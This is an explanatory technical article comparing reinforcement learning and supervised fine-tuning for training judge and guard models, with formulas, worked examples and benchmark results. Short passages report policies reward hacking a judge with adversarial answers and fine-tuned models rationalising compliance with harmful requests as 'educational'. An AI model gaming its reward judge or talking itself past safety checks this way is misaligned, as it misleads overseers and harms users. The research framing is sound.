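# Do judge models trained by reinforcement learning generalise better than those trained by supervised fine-tuning?

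## What is a judge model, and how do the two ways of training it differ?

A judge model is a language model that assesses the output of another model. It may pick the better of two answers, score an answer, or flag a text as harmful. Developers have used language models for this since about 2023 because older automatic metrics did it poorly. According to the survey *From Generation to Judgment* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2024), metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE count the words an answer shares with a reference text, which reveals little about the quality of an open-ended answer, since a good one could be worded in many ways.

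Any capable general model can act as a judge when prompted, but many developers train a smaller model for the job. The two main training methods are supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and reinforcement learning (RL). In SFT, the model learns to reproduce judgements it is given. In RL, it writes its own judgements and is rewarded for the correct ones. The judge is then used on material that its training data did not contain, such as new kinds of task, new forms of abuse and answers from newer models. Several research groups report that judges trained by RL handle such material better, but this is hard to check because the judges they compare usually differ in more than the training method.

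### What a judge takes in and gives out

A judge model $J$ receives $n$ candidate texts and returns a result $R$, which Li and colleagues write as $R = J(C_1, \dots, C_n)$. Judging one candidate is called pointwise and typically produces a score, while judging two is called pairwise and produces a choice between them. Most research on trained judges uses the pairwise form. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a mapping from a question and two responses to a verdict, optionally preceded by a written explanation. Some judges reason in writing before they decide, and others output a single word.

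A guard model is a judge model that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. In a deployed system, as *RSafe* (Zheng, Ji and colleagues, 2025) describes it, the guard first checks the user's prompt and blocks it if it breaks any written safety rule. If the prompt passes, the main model answers, and the guard checks the prompt and answer together before the user sees the answer. Formally, the guard computes $y = G(S, x)$, where $S$ is the set of safety rules, $x$ is the prompt or the prompt with its answer, and $y$ is the label.

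Developers use judges for evaluation and filtering. In evaluation, the judge replaces human graders, and its scores determine which model is rated better. In filtering, a guard model blocks harmful text, while other judges choose the best of several candidate answers or sort data for later training. For instance, in *Improve LLM-as-a-Judge Ability as a General Ability*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2025) used their judge to mark the better answer in each pair, then trained a chat model on those pairs.

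The third use of a judge is to provide the reward for training a policy, the model whose outputs the judge assesses. In a typical setup, described in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026), a small policy generates eight answers to a medical or scientific question, a judge scores them, and training pushes the policy towards the answers that scored well. A separate, stronger judge then grades the trained policy. The policy can learn to exploit errors in the reward, whereas errors in evaluation mislead the people who read the results.

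### Supervised fine-tuning, with and without reasoning

Suppose a judge compares two responses to the question of how long a train journey takes if the train leaves at 14:40 and arrives at 17:15. Response A gives 2 hours 35 minutes. Response B subtracts the hours and minutes separately, takes the minutes the wrong way round (40 − 15), and gives 3 hours 25 minutes. The right verdict is A. Let $x$ stand for the whole input (question, both responses, instructions to the judge), $v^*$ for the right verdict, $c$ for any reasoning the judge writes and $v$ for the verdict it reaches. The judge, with parameters $\theta$, assigns a probability $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ to every possible output $y = (c, v)$.

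Label-only SFT leaves out the reasoning. The target is the verdict alone, and training lowers the loss

$$L_{\text{label}} = -\log \pi_\theta(v^* \mid x).$$

If the judge gives "A" a probability of 0.6, the loss is 0.51, and at 0.9 the loss is 0.11. The procedure does not require an explanation of why "A" is right, so a data set of inputs and correct labels is enough.

Trace distillation has the judge copy a stronger model's written reasoning together with its verdict. Call the stronger model's text $y^T = (c^T, v^*)$. A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), and the loss adds up over the tokens:

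$$L_{\text{trace}} = -\sum_{t} \log \pi_\theta(y^T_t \mid x, y^T_{<t}).$$

For the train question, the target might be a paragraph that gives the time from 14:40 to 17:00, adds the last quarter of an hour, compares the total with each response and ends in "A". To produce such paragraphs, Yu and colleagues asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, for step-by-step judgements and kept a judgement only if GPT-4o chose the right answer in both orders of presentation. They also balanced the data so that the longer answer was right as often as the shorter one.

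This loss weights every token in the target equally. If a trace has 500 tokens and the verdict is one of them, the other 499 terms in the sum depend on the teacher's wording and arithmetic. A judge can therefore lower its loss considerably by sounding more like GPT-4o, even if its verdicts don't improve.

### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adds wrong judgements to the data. Each training item holds two complete judgements of the same input: $y^+$, which reaches the right verdict, and $y^-$, which does not. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived the loss

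$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right),$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy of the model from before this stage, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ is a constant that sets how strongly the loss holds the model to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, both logarithms are zero, and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. Suppose that training then raises the log-probability of the right judgement by 5 and lowers that of the wrong one by 5. With $\beta = 0.1$, the value that both Yu's and Singh's teams used, the bracket equals 1 and the loss drops to 0.31. The size of the next update shrinks as well, because the gradient carries a weight that is large when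 the model still ranks the pair wrongly and small once it ranks it correctly.

The pairs can come from a teacher model or from the judge itself. Singh and colleagues sampled several judgements per input from GPT-4o and kept only the inputs where it was right at least once and wrong at least once. Yu's team took the questions GPT-4o had failed on, sampled six judgements for each from their own fine-tuned model, and paired right ones with wrong ones. Both teams finished building their pairs before DPO began and did not change them during training.

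### Online reinforcement learning and GRPO

Online RL has no target text at all. The judge reads the train question and writes its own reasoning and verdict, and a simple program compares the verdict with the label. With $r = 1$ for a right verdict and $r = 0$ for a wrong one, training maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{(c,v)\sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(v, v^*)\big] - \beta\, D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

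The second term is a penalty that grows as the judge's output probabilities drift from those of the frozen copy. Unlike in the earlier formulas, the subscript of the inner expectation shows that the outputs come from $\pi_\theta$, the judge at that point in training. The reward here is an outcome reward, which depends on the verdict and ignores the reasoning, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a correct verdict reached by sound reasoning.

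Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), for years the standard algorithm for this, trains a second network to predict how much reward an output will earn and reinforces outputs that earn more than predicted. It also clips each update to limit how much any one batch can change the model.

Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) keeps the clipping and dispenses with the second network. According to *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced it to cut the cost of PPO when training a mathematics model. The judge writes a group of $G$ outputs for the same input, and the average reward of the group takes the place of the prediction. Each output receives an advantage

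$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)},$$

and each token $t$ of that output contributes

$$m_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \bar{\rho}_{i,t}A_i\big),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the probability of the token under the updated judge divided by its probability under the judge that wrote it, and $\bar{\rho}_{i,t}$ is the same ratio clipped to the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. Training maximises the average of these contributions, taken first over the tokens of each output and then over the group and the inputs, minus the same penalty for drift as before. A positive advantage raises the probability of every token in the output and a negative one lowers it. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a common choice, the push on a token stops once its probability has moved by a fifth in the intended direction.

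Suppose the judge writes eight judgements of the train question and six end in "A". The rewards are six ones and two zeros, with a mean of 0.75 and a standard deviation of 0.433. Each right judgement gets an advantage of $(1 - 0.75)/0.433 = +0.58$, and each wrong one gets $(0 - 0.75)/0.433 = -1.73$. The advantages sum to zero, so the two wrong judgements together carry as much weight as the six right ones. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from the question.

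| Right verdicts out of 8 | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong | Without the division: right / wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.331 | +2.65 | −0.38 | +0.875 / −0.125 |
| 4 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 | +0.50 / −0.50 |
| 6 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 | +0.25 / −0.75 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.331 | +0.38 | −2.65 | +0.125 / −0.875 |
| 8 | 1.00 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 / – |

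*OR Else* (2026) points out that the result depends on which convention an implementation uses for the standard deviation. Dividing by seven instead of eight inside the square root would change +0.58 and −1.73 to +0.54 and −1.62. Adding a small constant to the denominator prevents division by zero when all rewards are equal. Dividing by the standard deviation at all is open to dispute. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that it gives extra weight to questions on which the outputs nearly all agree, but that leaving it out would shrink the signal from hard questions that the model rarely gets right. Zheng and colleagues leave it out when training their guard model.

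The reward can also be more elaborate than one for a correct verdict and zero for a wrong one. Zheng's team gave partial credit for setting out the reasoning in the required format. In *J1*, a judge from Meta, Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried giving a reward only if the judge chose correctly in both orders of the two responses. They also tried a negative reward for wrong verdicts, and scores rose from 42.0 to 44.9 on one benchmark but fell from 48.3 to 42.0 on another. This is odd, because rewards of 1 and −1 produce exactly the same advantages, +0.58 and −1.73, as rewards of 1 and 0. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation cancels the rescaling. Unless their code skipped the division, or some outputs earned a third value, the two settings gave the same training signal, and the six-point gap on a test of 205 pairs was probably noise between runs.

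### What each recipe needs

| Recipe | What the judge learns from | A teacher's reasoning | Correct verdicts | Fresh samples from the judge during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label-only SFT | The right verdict | No | Yes | No |
| Trace distillation | A stronger model's reasoning and verdict | Yes | Yes, to discard wrong traces | No |
| DPO | Fixed pairs of a right and a wrong judgement | Usual, not required | Yes, to sort the pairs | No |
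| GRPO | Its own judgements, scored | No | Yes | Yes |

Singh and colleagues distinguish SFT and DPO, which they describe as training on a teacher's outputs, from RL, which trains directly on inputs and labels. This distinction holds for most published judges, though label-only SFT also needs only inputs and labels.

Correct verdicts are easy to get when an answer can be checked, but hard to get otherwise. Whitehouse's team therefore built pairs of responses in which they already knew which was worse. For 5,000 mathematics problems, the worse response was one that missed the known answer. For 17,000 ordinary chat requests, they had a model distort the request and answer the distorted version, and they counted that answer as the worse one. Singh's team paired right and wrong answers from the same model, so that their judges could not tell them apart by differences in style between models.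 These choices affect what a judge learns under any of the four recipes.

### Why evidence about DPO is not evidence about GRPO

Researchers often count DPO as reinforcement learning. Li and colleagues list it under that heading in their survey, next to methods that reward a judge's own sampled reasoning. The label has a mathematical basis, because Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the same goal as online RL, which is a high reward with a penalty for drifting from the reference model. The best possible model for that goal is the reference model with each output's probability multiplied by $\exp(r/\beta)$ and then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward expresses it in terms of the model's own probabilities, and the rescaling factor cancels when one compares two outputs for the same input. The resulting DPO loss needs no separate reward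 and no sampling during training, and Rafailov and colleagues call the method "RL-free".

The shared goal does not guarantee similar judges, because the two methods learn from different outputs. Suppose that halfway through training the judge starts to favour Response B because B shows more steps. Under GRPO, that mistake appears among the eight samples and immediately receives a negative advantage. DPO corrects it only if a pair in the fixed data contains it. Whitehouse and colleagues trained their GRPO judge on the data used for EvalPlanner, an earlier judge that had gone through two rounds of DPO, so the two can be compared. On PPE, a large benchmark of response pairs, the GRPO judge scored 5.7 points higher at 8 billion parameters and 1.7 points higher at 70 billion. On RewardBench, another widely used test, the larger DPO judge scored half a point higher. Findings about how well DPO-trained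 judges handle new material therefore do not establish how well GRPO-trained judges do. This limit applies to the findings of Singh's team, which trained judges with SFT, DPO and the two combined.

Many judges labelled "RL" go through SFT first, commonly on reasoning traces from another model, and RL only refines the result. *JudgePanel* (2026) lists two well-known judges, DeepSeek-GRM and CompassJudger2, as "SFT+RL", and Whitehouse's team put the first stage of DeepSeek-GRM at 1.27 million items of judge data, against 237,000 for the RL stage. *Advancing Multimodal Judge Models through a Capability-Oriented Benchmark and MCTS-Driven Data Generation* (2026) uses the same order for judges of images and text. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), the reasoning judges succeeded only when they had access to a stronger judge's reasoning during training.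 J1 and RSafe instead apply RL directly to a general instruction-following model. For judges trained in both stages, a good score on unfamiliar inputs could come from either stage, and only a comparison with the same model before RL can show which.

### What can be unfamiliar about an input

Researchers call an input out-of-distribution (OOD) when it comes from a different source or process than the training data. The term covers several different situations, and a judge may handle one well and another badly.

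A judge may face a new task format on a familiar subject. In *Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning for Enhanced Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), judges trained to answer yes or no about a single image had to choose between two images, still on the basis of safety or how well an image matched its caption. A judge may also face a new subject in the same format, as when one trained on mathematics is tested on law or medicine. Even new questions from the same collection are a mild shift of this second kind. Singh's judges did worse on them than on new answers to questions they had seen in training.

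Guard models face two shifts of their own. One is a harm category missing from the training data. Zheng's team give the example of a user who asks how to download Netflix shows without paying, when the guard's training covered violence and illegal tactics but not copyright. If the operator adds a copyright rule to the guard's instructions, the guard has to apply a rule it wasn't trained on. Without that rule, it has to recognise a harm that neither its training nor its instructions mention. The other shift is an unfamiliar style of attack, such as a new kind of jailbreak, which is a prompt worded to get past a model's safety training, for example through role-play or an odd encoding. The training data may already cover the harm behind such a prompt.

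The strength of the model being judged can also vary. Singh and colleagues separate the distribution of questions from the distribution of responses, so that they can change one while holding the other fixed. They trained judges on answers from either a weaker or a stronger group of models, then tested them on answers from the other group. The weaker models solved 17 to 26 per cent of a set of olympiad-style mathematics problems, and the stronger models solved 42 to 50 per cent.

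The last shift occurs when a policy is optimised against the judge, and its outputs move towards whatever that particular judge overrates. The other shifts exist independently of the judge, so researchers could in principle collect examples of them beforehand. When a policy gains a high score without the quality that the score should measure, researchers call this reward hacking. The policies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* learned to write adversarial answers, which also scored highly on a public benchmark with a different judge.

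### How to score a judge

Accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the label. For pairs in random order, guessing yields 50 per cent.

Guard models need something else, since harmful texts are often a small minority. Take 1,000 prompts of which 100 are unsafe. A guard that calls everything safe is 90 per cent accurate and useless. The usual measure is F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that really are unsafe) with recall (the share of unsafe texts that the guard flags):

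$$F_1 = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}.$$

A guard that flags 90 of the prompts, 60 of them correctly, has a precision of 0.67, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.63. The guard that flags nothing has an F1 of zero. F1 also depends on how common unsafe texts are, so a guard's score can rise or fall on a new benchmark with no change in its behaviour. If half of the 1,000 prompts were unsafe, and the guard caught unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged safe ones at the same rates as before, its F1 would be 0.73.

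Pairwise judges have a different fault. Many favour whichever response comes first, or whichever comes second. Consistent accuracy exposes this by running every pair in both orders and counting it only if both verdicts are right:

$$\text{Acc} = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{x \in P} \mathbb{1}\big[v(x) = v^*(x)\ \text{and}\ v(\bar{x}) = v^*(\bar{x})\big],$$

where $P$ is the set of test pairs, $\bar{x}$ is the input $x$ with the two responses swapped, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A coin-flipper scores 25 per cent on this measure, and a judge that always picks the first response scores zero. The gap between the two kinds of accuracy can be wide. On the part of PPE with checkable answers, Whitehouse and colleagues measured an untrained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at 54.7 per cent in one order and 54.1 in the other, and at 30.2 per cent in both,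 which is about what two unrelated guesses at those rates would produce. Their GRPO judge of the same size reached 59.2 and 58.4 in the single orders and 39.1 in both. Paying reward only for pairs judged correctly both ways lifted the last figure to 43.9 while the single-order figures hardly moved. A pointwise judge, which scores each response alone, cannot favour a position, though it can give both responses the same score and so fail to choose. Published tables often mix the measures: the main results for J1 give single-order accuracy on PPE, RewardBench and RM-Bench, and consistent accuracy on JudgeBench and FollowBenchEval.

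## Why would reinforcement learning be expected to help a judge on unfamiliar inputs?

The expectation comes from research on a card game and street navigation. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, a Meta model that handles text and images, on both tasks and tested it under changed rules. In the card game, the model sees four playing cards and must write an equation that uses each number once and equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt stated the rule each time. In the navigation task, the model follows written directions through real streets. It gave its moves as compass directions in training, but as relative directions such as "left" or "slightly right" in the test.

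Every model began with a round of SFT. From that checkpoint, one copy continued with SFT and another with PPO, each using the same amount of compute.

| Test under the changed rule | Shared checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Card game, text (% solved) | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Card game, images (% solved) | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text (% of steps right) | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
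| Navigation, images (% of steps right) | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL also did better when only the appearance of the cards changed. Before training, the model solved 23.6 per cent of hands with red suits. After training on black suits, that rose to 41.2 per cent with RL and fell to 13.7 per cent with SFT.

These experiments did not train a judge. The closest parallel is a guard model that has to apply safety rules its operator has just rewritten. But in the experiments, a program checked each attempt, and the model could use that feedback to try again. Under the changed card rule, RL added 5.99 points with ten rounds of checking and 0.48 with one. A judge normally gives one verdict and gets no feedback, so the smaller figure is the better guide to how much RL would help it.

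RL's success also depended on the SFT before it. Without initial SFT, the model produced rambling output and RL failed to improve the model. When Chu's team started from an overtrained SFT checkpoint, RL could not restore performance under the new rule. Both results matter for judges that go through SFT first.

Some later studies tested tasks closer to judging. *Reasoning Before Translation* (2026) reports that Jungo and Fischer (2025) found RL handled unseen classes in document classification better than SFT, and that Med-RLVR found an eight-point advantage for RL on unfamiliar medical multiple-choice questions. Researchers have offered several explanations for such results that lead to different expectations for judges.

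### The judge learns from its own outputs

A judge trained by trace distillation learns only from continuing text that its teacher wrote, but in use it continues its own. After a mistake in its reasoning, it has to continue from a passage unlike anything in its training data, and mistakes are likely to be more common on unfamiliar inputs. A judge trained by GRPO has made such mistakes during training and been rewarded for recovering from them. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) cites an earlier form of this idea, a 2011 result that learning from one's own actions can beat copying an expert's recorded ones, even when the same expert provides the supervision.

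On this account, RL should have a larger advantage over trace distillation when the reasoning is long and the input strange. It should have little advantage if the judge outputs a single word, because the judge then has no text of its own to go wrong in. The mathematics supports this. For a judge that outputs only a verdict, with a reward of 1 or 0, and leaving aside clipping and the penalty for drift, the gradient of the expected reward is

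$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[r] = \pi_\theta(v^* \mid x)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(v^* \mid x).$$

Label-only SFT follows the same gradient without the factor in front, so on any one question both methods push the verdict the same way and differ only in how hard. If the judge gives the right verdict a probability of 0.1, RL pushes a tenth as hard as SFT. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which changes the factor to $\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$, where $p$ is that probability. This gives 0.33 at $p = 0.1$ and 3 at $p = 0.9$. With either factor, RL gives less weight than SFT to questions that the judge gets confidently wrong. This might keep the judge from memorising mislabelled pairs, but it is a much weaker reason to expect good judgement on new material.

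The source of the training text may matter more than the algorithm. In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics and tested it on twelve other reasoning tasks. RL raised the model's average score on those tasks from 33.8 to 43.8. SFT on one correct solution per problem gave a lower average, but it came closer to RL when the solutions came from the RL-trained copy of the model than when they came from Qwen3-14B, a stronger model. SFT did better on a mix of 70 per cent solutions from the RL-trained copy and 30 per cent from Qwen3-14B than on either kind alone.

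### Any route to the right verdict earns the reward

A judge can solve the train question from the previous section in several ways. It can count forward from 14:40, convert both times to minutes past midnight and subtract (1,035 − 880 = 155), or add each response's answer to the departure time and check whether the train arrives at 17:15. Trace distillation lowers the loss only for the method that the teacher used, while GRPO gives the same reward for all of them. A judge that keeps several methods can switch to another when one doesn't work on an unfamiliar question.

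There is some evidence that SFT narrows a model in this way. *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization* (2026) tested models on new combinations of familiar elements and reported that RL kept them from copying the most common training patterns. The paper on RM-R1, a reasoning judge, also claims that distillation overfits.

But SFT can also learn many solution methods if its training data contain them. Hou's team noticed that comparisons usually give RL eight outputs per problem and SFT only one, so they increased SFT's share in steps. With about 39,000 correct solutions, as many as RL had produced, SFT came close to RL on the other reasoning tasks. With about 138,000 solutions, as many as RL had sampled in total, it matched RL. The team then used another model to label the solution methods. They found 138 methods, most of them rare, and showed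 that larger data sets covered more of the rare ones. SFT overtook RL when trained on a blend of sources, but 90 per cent of that blend came from the RL-trained model, so this approach still needed an RL run.

This suggests that, for judges, RL should beat distillation from one trace per question, and that the gap should shrink as the number of traces per question grows. A drawback is that RL rewards any reasoning that reaches the right verdict, including reasoning that relies on a shortcut, a cue that predicts the right verdict in the training data but that the verdict should not depend on.

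### Training disturbs the base model less

A judge trained on mathematics and then asked to compare two legal answers has to get its knowledge of law from the base model. If training has damaged that knowledge, the judge will do badly however well it learned to compare.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured how much RL and SFT damage a model's existing abilities. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on mathematics, chemistry questions or the use of software tools, and tested it on six unrelated benchmarks. They tried dozens of settings for each method to compare models that were equally good at the new task. The RL models kept their old abilities almost intact, while the SFT models lost a good deal, most of all after training on mathematics. The team trained the RL models without a penalty for drifting from the base model, so such a penalty can't explain the result.

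Their explanation is that a task often has many equally good solutions. RL starts from what the model already tends to write and shifts probability towards the outputs that succeed, so it reaches a solution close to the base model. SFT moves the model towards its training targets, even if they are far from the base model. The team measured this distance by KL divergence, which GRPO also uses to penalise drift. A curve based on that distance alone accounted for 96 per cent of the variation in forgetting in a small image-recognition experiment, and 71 per cent in the language models. SFT did as well as RL when its targets came from an RL-trained model. In the image experiment, it did better than RL when the team calculated the correct targets nearest to the base model and trained on those.

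*Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?* (2026) found a similar contrast inside the models. SFT quickly added highly specialised internal features, while RL largely preserved the base model's features. Disabling a small set of features made the RL models worse, and amplifying the same set in a base model improved its performance on tasks it had not been trained on. But RL's advantage may depend on the initial model. In the simulations in *Retaining by Doing* (2025), RL caused less forgetting than SFT when the initial model spread its probability over several distinct kinds of output, but SFT could cause less when the initial model had only one.

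If forgetting is the main problem, RL should help most on subjects that the base model knows and the judge's training data omit. It should not help with an attack style that the base model never recognised, because there is nothing to preserve. The explanation also doesn't favour RL for a judge that outputs only "A" or "B". Each question then has only one correct output, so RL cannot favour correct outputs that are closer to the base model's. Testing the base model, before any judge training, on the same unfamiliar inputs would help to show whether forgetting is the problem, because a judge that scores below its base model has lost some ability, as Chu's SFT models had.

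### Wrong verdicts carry a penalty

SFT trains the judge only on good judgements, whereas reinforcement learning with GRPO also makes the judge less likely to produce the bad ones it has written during training. One might expect this to remove biases such as favouring the longer response, which a judge can keep under SFT as long as no training target contradicts them.

The evidence that penalising wrong answers helps a judge on unfamiliar inputs is weak. Shenfeld and colleagues compared four methods on science questions. GRPO and a simpler version that rewarded right answers and ignored wrong ones trained on the model's own outputs. SFT and SimPO, a relative of DPO that also trains on wrong answers, used fixed data. The two methods that used the model's own outputs caused similarly little forgetting, and the penalty made no clear difference. The experiment measured forgetting, so a penalty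 could still matter for new inputs. But Hou's team got better transfer from SFT after they added about 98,000 solutions with wrong final answers to the training targets, perhaps because much of the working in them was sound.

Copying a wrong pairwise judgement would teach a judge the opposite of the correct verdict, whereas a wrong solution to a mathematics problem may still contain useful steps. But with only two possible verdicts, training that makes the right one more likely also makes the wrong one less likely. An explicit penalty for wrong judgements can therefore help mainly by discouraging the reasoning that leads to them. Training a judge using GRPO with and without negative advantages would show whether the penalty helps.

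### Supervised fine-tuning can generalise too

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* that SFT often looks worse than it is because researchers test it under poor conditions. They trained base models on 20,480 mathematics problems, using long reasoning traces from Qwen3-32B that ended in the correct answer, and then tested the models on other subjects.

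Training length made a large difference. Qwen3-14B-Base started at 41.8 per cent on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell to 28.3 after 20 training steps and reached 63.3 after 640. A single pass through the data took 80 steps, so a study that stopped there would have missed much of the gain. Data quality also mattered. Human-written solutions of mixed quality to the same problems cut the model's coding score from 37.5 to 20.4, while the checked traces raised it to 55.1. The base model mattered too. The 1.7-billion-parameter version gained little from the same data and got worse on some tests, apparently because it copied the length of the traces without the reasoning. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026) also tries to close the gap between RL and SFT, in models of images and text, by filtering the SFT training data.

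Ren's team then compared SFT with GRPO directly. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each method for 640 updates, using the same problems, batch size and limit on response length. They ran GRPO twice, and only one of the runs rewarded correct formatting when the answer was wrong.

| Benchmark | Base model | SFT | GRPO, format reward only if right | GRPO, format reward always |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 77.8 | 95.1 | 86.6 | 86.0 |
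| AIME24 (competition mathematics) | 14.7 | 66.0 | 19.7 | 17.0 |
| LiveCodeBench (coding) | 37.5 | 55.1 | 44.0 | 43.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 41.8 | 63.3 | 51.2 | 49.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (broad knowledge) | 61.8 | 74.4 | 70.9 | 69.4 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up facts) | 54.7 | 72.8 | 67.5 | 70.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 64.2 | 68.9 | 65.9 | 69.7 |

SFT won on all five reasoning benchmarks, while results on general abilities were mixed. Ren and colleagues warn against reading this as a ranking of the methods, because they did not match total compute or the number of tokens generated, and GRPO is sensitive to reward design. SFT also had a teacher more than twice the model's size, whereas GRPO had only the right answers. GRPO raised the AIME24 score from 14.7 to 19.7 at best, and this small gain suggests that its runs were far from the best that RL can do.

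HaluEval is a judging task in which the model reads an answer, a reply in a dialogue or a summary, and says yes or no to whether it contains false information. Training on mathematics improved scores under both methods. SFT scored 1.9 points higher than the better GRPO run, but with 3,000 test items that gap could be chance. Part of the improvement may come from the form of the replies, since the base model wrote 5,300 tokens on average in reply to these yes-or-no questions.

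SFT brought gains but also weakened safety, which could matter for guard models. After training on the long traces, the 14-billion-parameter model complied with 53.7 per cent of harmful requests, up from 20.0. When it was trained on the same solutions without the exploratory reasoning, it complied with 23.3 per cent. The model's reasoning often led it to comply, for instance by concluding that the request was educational. A guard that reasons this way might pass a harmful prompt, but Ren's team tested only whether the model would answer harmful requests, not whether it would flag them.

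### What a judge experiment has to hold fixed

A fair test trains both judges from the same base model or starting checkpoint, on the same questions and labels. Either both should reason in writing or neither should, because most of the reasons to expect an advantage from RL disappear when the output is a single word. Comparing label-only SFT with GRPO with reasoning changes both the training method and whether the judge reasons in writing.

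The SFT judge should also train on as many judgements per question as the RL judge samples, and at least one version should train on its own correct judgements instead of a teacher's. If that version does as well as the GRPO judge on unfamiliar inputs, the advantage comes from training on self-generated text, and a developer could get it without RL.

Both judges need enough training and a proper hyperparameter search. The experimenter should choose the final checkpoints on held-out data from the training distribution, since choosing them on the unfamiliar test would leak information about that test into the selection. GRPO has to generate every judgement it learns from, so equal numbers of updates do not mean equal compute. A study can match either updates or compute, and should report both.

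Format errors should be counted separately. In Hou's experiments, the model fine-tuned on Qwen3-14B's solutions scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro, while the RL model scored 45.7. Guessing among the test's ten options would give about 10 per cent, so the SFT model must usually have failed to give its answer in a form the scoring program could read. A judge can fail in the same way if it writes "the first response is better" when the program accepts only a single letter.

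## Do RL-trained judges do better on new datasets, subjects and task formats?

At least three research groups have trained an SFT judge and an RL judge from the same starting model on the same data, then tested both on unfamiliar material. The RL judge scored 5 to 33 points higher across the three studies. But in two of them only the RL judge reasoned before giving its verdict, and in two SFT made the judge worse than the starting model, which accounts for much of the gap.

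### A new dataset in the same format

*JudgeLRM* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges from two small Alibaba models, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The training data came from JudgeLM, which contains 100,000 comparisons in which GPT-4 scored two answers to the same question from 1 to 10. One copy of each model was trained by SFT and another by GRPO, with no SFT beforehand. The judges were then tested on an unfamiliar dataset, PandaLM, which has about 1,000 comparisons that people labelled as a win, a loss or a tie. This is a mild shift because the judge still compares two answers to an everyday request, although the questions and the source of the labels are different.

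The reward has four parts:

$$r = r_{\text{format}} + r_{\text{relation}} + r_{\text{absolute}} + r_{\text{confidence}}.$$

Suppose GPT-4 gave two answers 8 and 4, and the judge gives them 9 and 4. The judge earns 1 for correct formatting, 2 for ranking the answers correctly, 0.6 because its scores differ from GPT-4's by no more than two points in total, and 0.2 because the gap between its scores is at least as wide as GPT-4's. The total is 3.8. If the judge gave them 5 and 6 instead, it would earn 1 for formatting and lose 1.5 for the wrong ranking, for a total of −0.5.

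| Judge | Agreement on JudgeLM (familiar) | Agreement on PandaLM (new) | F1 on PandaLM (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, untrained | 72.3 | 68.5 | 51.6 |
| 3B, SFT | 83.6 | 70.6 | 66.1 |
| 3B, GRPO | 83.7 | 77.7 | 72.1 |
| 7B, untrained | 76.9 | 64.0 | 59.8 |
| 7B, SFT | 82.0 | 73.6 | 68.0 |
| 7B, GRPO | 83.7 | 78.3 | 75.1 |

SFT and GRPO have nearly the same agreement (accuracy) on the familiar data, but on PandaLM GRPO leads by 7.1 points at 3 billion parameters and 4.7 at 7 billion. Its lead in F1 is smaller for the 3-billion model, at 6.0 points, than for the 7-billion model, at 7.1. F1 on PandaLM is averaged over wins, losses and ties, so ties count as much as each of the other two labels although they make up only about a tenth of the test. Since the two measures give opposite trends, the results don't show whether the advantage of RL grows or shrinks with model size. SFT can also carry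 over to a new dataset, since both SFT judges beat their untrained versions on PandaLM.

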